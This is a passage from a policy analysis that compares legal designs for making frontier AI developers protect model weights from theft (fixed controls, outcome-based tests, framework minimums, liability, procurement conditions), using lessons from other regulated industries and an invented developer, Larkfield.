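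Making a standard compulsory did not ensure compliance either. The Pentagon required contractors to protect sensitive defence information but at first let them certify their own compliance. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place, with some lacking even multifactor login. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment.

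The federal health department had a similar experience. At first it relied mainly on healthcare organisations' own assessments of their security, and when it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. These two cases are the study's best evidence that a legal minimum needs independent checks. They also cast doubt on whether bank customers could judge Larkfield's security from its own statements, since the Pentagon could not judge its contractors' security that way.

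Outside checks can fail too. Researchers found that some scanning tools used for certification in the payment card industry missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws sometimes received certificates. A regulator would need to check the testers' work occasionally, as the environmental officials in Gujarat did.

Staffing was another common problem. More than a million organisations must follow the health privacy rules. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent, to just 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. Some federal agencies used cloud services without approval because the approval process was delayed. A frontier AI regulator would have the advantage of inspecting only a handful of companies. But each inspection would need people with scarce skills, and the government's AI testing centre already has a small budget.

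The best evidence for the objection about ageing rules comes from the chemical industry. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants considered the standards irrelevant to them. The law behind the programme expired in 2023, so the department could no longer enforce the standards. A regulator with a sensible standard can therefore still fail if nobody maintains the standard or Congress does not renew the regulator's powers.

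The study also supports the worry about small companies. Startups with fewer than 50 employees reported that federal security requirements kept them out of defence work, and small healthcare providers struggled to carry out the required risk assessments. These examples are much less relevant to a law that covers only companies able to train frontier models than to one that also covers smaller developers.

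Mitch and colleagues outline four options for AI without recommending a single one: mandatory government standards, security conditions for selling to the government, an industry certification scheme and voluntary cooperation. They expect mandatory standards to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers believe advanced AI is and whether market incentives are strong enough. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the central disagreement, because no one can tell from the industries they studied how much damage a stolen AI model would do.

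### Ways to write the rule

People who agree that developers should be more secure can still disagree about how the law should make them so.

| Design | What Larkfield would have to do | Who decides what is good enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controls | Install the measures on a list | The regulator, when it writes the list | The list goes out of date |
| Outcome-based level | Be able to stop a named class of attacker | An examiner, for each company | Success is hard to verify |
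| Regulator's minimum for frameworks | Publish and follow a framework that meets the minimum | The regulator, in each review | The minimum may leave out weight security |
| Liability | Pay for harm caused by careless security | A court, after the harm | Victims may never trace the harm to the theft |
| Procurement conditions | Meet the terms of a government contract | The government as buyer | Companies can decline the contract |

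#### Fixed controls and outcome-based levels

Fixed security controls suit companies with similar systems. The payment card rules can be detailed because banks and shops handle much the same kind of data. Frontier AI developers probably have enough in common for a list of basic controls. The payment card rules also let a company use a different method if it can show that the method achieves the same aim, which seems worth copying for AI.

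The rules for chemical plants instead set 18 security objectives. Each plant had to look for its own weaknesses and write a plan, which the government reviewed. This allowed for differences between sites. For example, a university that stores dangerous chemicals in one building might do better to control access to that building than to fence the whole campus.

For AI, Mitch and colleagues give the example of an objective to stop sophisticated state attackers from reaching, stealing or tampering with model weights. Probably no developer could comply today with a law that required complete success. A more practical rule would require a system to withstand a specified test, such as an attack by government specialists with a fixed amount of time and money. The NSA and CISA already have teams that could run such tests, but government testers are scarce, and CISA lost some of its team in early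 2025.

Mitch and colleagues outline a mandatory scheme that combines the two approaches. All covered developers would install a basic set of controls, perhaps close to SL3. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would also have to meet objectives aimed at SL3 and SL4, and government specialists would test their defences. This seems better than either approach alone, because an inspector can check the basic controls quickly and spend more time on the harder question of whether the defences would hold.

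However, the scheme covers models that are too small. Its lowest tier applies to models trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, at most a thousandth of the frontier threshold. Read literally, the scheme would require a small laboratory to register a modest model and install controls designed to stop organised criminals. The laboratory could then certify its own compliance, although the study's cases show how unreliable self-certification is. It would be better to drop this tier and have inspectors spend their time on frontier models.

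Penalties also have to be large enough to change a developer's decision. In the invented example, Larkfield saves $90 million by refusing to improve its security. Mitch and colleagues suggest that fines for critical violations could begin at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day. After 16 days, the fines would equal Larkfield's saving. But they also suggest capping total fines at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2 per cent. A 2 per cent cap would keep fines below $90 million for any company with yearly revenue under $4.5 billion. The scheme's power to suspend training or deployment would therefore matter more than its fines, at least for smaller frontier developers.

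#### A minimum for published frameworks

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* builds on the frameworks that state laws require developers to publish, so developers would need fewer new processes than under the other mandatory designs. Each developer would still write its own framework, but a federal regulator would set a minimum that every framework had to meet.

The plan would cover companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would include a startup with a powerful model and no customers. Government examiners would check whether Larkfield followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Private assessors might later take over some of the compliance checks, but the government would always judge the framework's adequacy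 itself.

ARI's minimum would apply to five risk areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and AI systems acting autonomously. Theft of weights is not a separate area. The regulator could add it, or treat secure storage as part of the response to the other risks, but the statute would need to make this clear. Otherwise Brindle might meet the minimum by running excellent tests for biological weapons, without fixing its weak password system.

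ARI also wants the minimum to rise as safety research improves, and says changes should never leave the public less protected. This would stop companies from weakening their promises under pressure from competitors. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if better methods made it unnecessary, but it might struggle to prove that the public would be as safe, because nobody can measure the chance of a theft precisely. Expensive controls could then stay in force after they stopped being useful. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would force a review, but the plan could also lapse, as the chemical programme did.

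#### Liability

An advantage of liability is that officials don't need to choose a level of security. If courts made Larkfield pay for harm caused by its careless security, Larkfield would have to count some of the loss to others as its own. On the earlier figures, spending the $150 million becomes worthwhile for Larkfield once it expects to pay 15 per cent of the $20 billion loss to others.

California's SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek damages for catastrophes caused by a developer's failure to take reasonable care. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law already imposes a general duty of reasonable care, so the bill would partly have made an existing duty more specific. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the three later state bills it compared dropped developer liability, one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047.

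The threat of a lawsuit is likely to be a weak incentive to prevent the theft of weights. A hospital would have to show that the attackers used a stolen copy of Larkfield's model and that better security would have stopped the theft. If victims proved this only one time in ten, Larkfield would expect to pay $2 billion of the $20 billion loss, and the security spending would be worth only $120 million to it, so it would still decline to spend the money. A company can also go bankrupt before paying for a very large disaster.

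Liability would work better alongside a published standard, because a court could then compare Larkfield's defences with something more definite than "reasonable care". The legislature would have to decide whether meeting the standard would protect Larkfield from lawsuits. ARI opposes any such protection. Without it, Larkfield would still have a reason to deal with dangers the standard had missed, but the standard would be less attractive to developers.

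#### Procurement conditions

The government could act fastest by setting security requirements for the AI developers it buys from. Under the approach Mitch and colleagues describe, the White House budget office would set the policy, and federal contracts would require developers to obtain a security authorisation. This would not need a new act of Congress. Outside assessors would test each developer, and those that failed to correct serious problems could lose their authorisation.

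Larkfield would accept these terms, and the security spending in the example, only if federal work brought it at least $90 million in extra profit. The government would therefore have the most influence over developers that depended on its business, whether or not they had the most dangerous models.

According to Mitch and colleagues, companies can already offer models to federal agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to their own development systems. The proposed scheme is meant to cover the developer as well as the cloud service.

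Its requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the data. A model used with personnel records would need up to SL3, one used with law enforcement or infrastructure data would need SL4, and one used with secret intelligence would need SL5. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024. Until it becomes possible, the government would have to lower the requirement, grant exceptions or do without frontier models for its most sensitive work.
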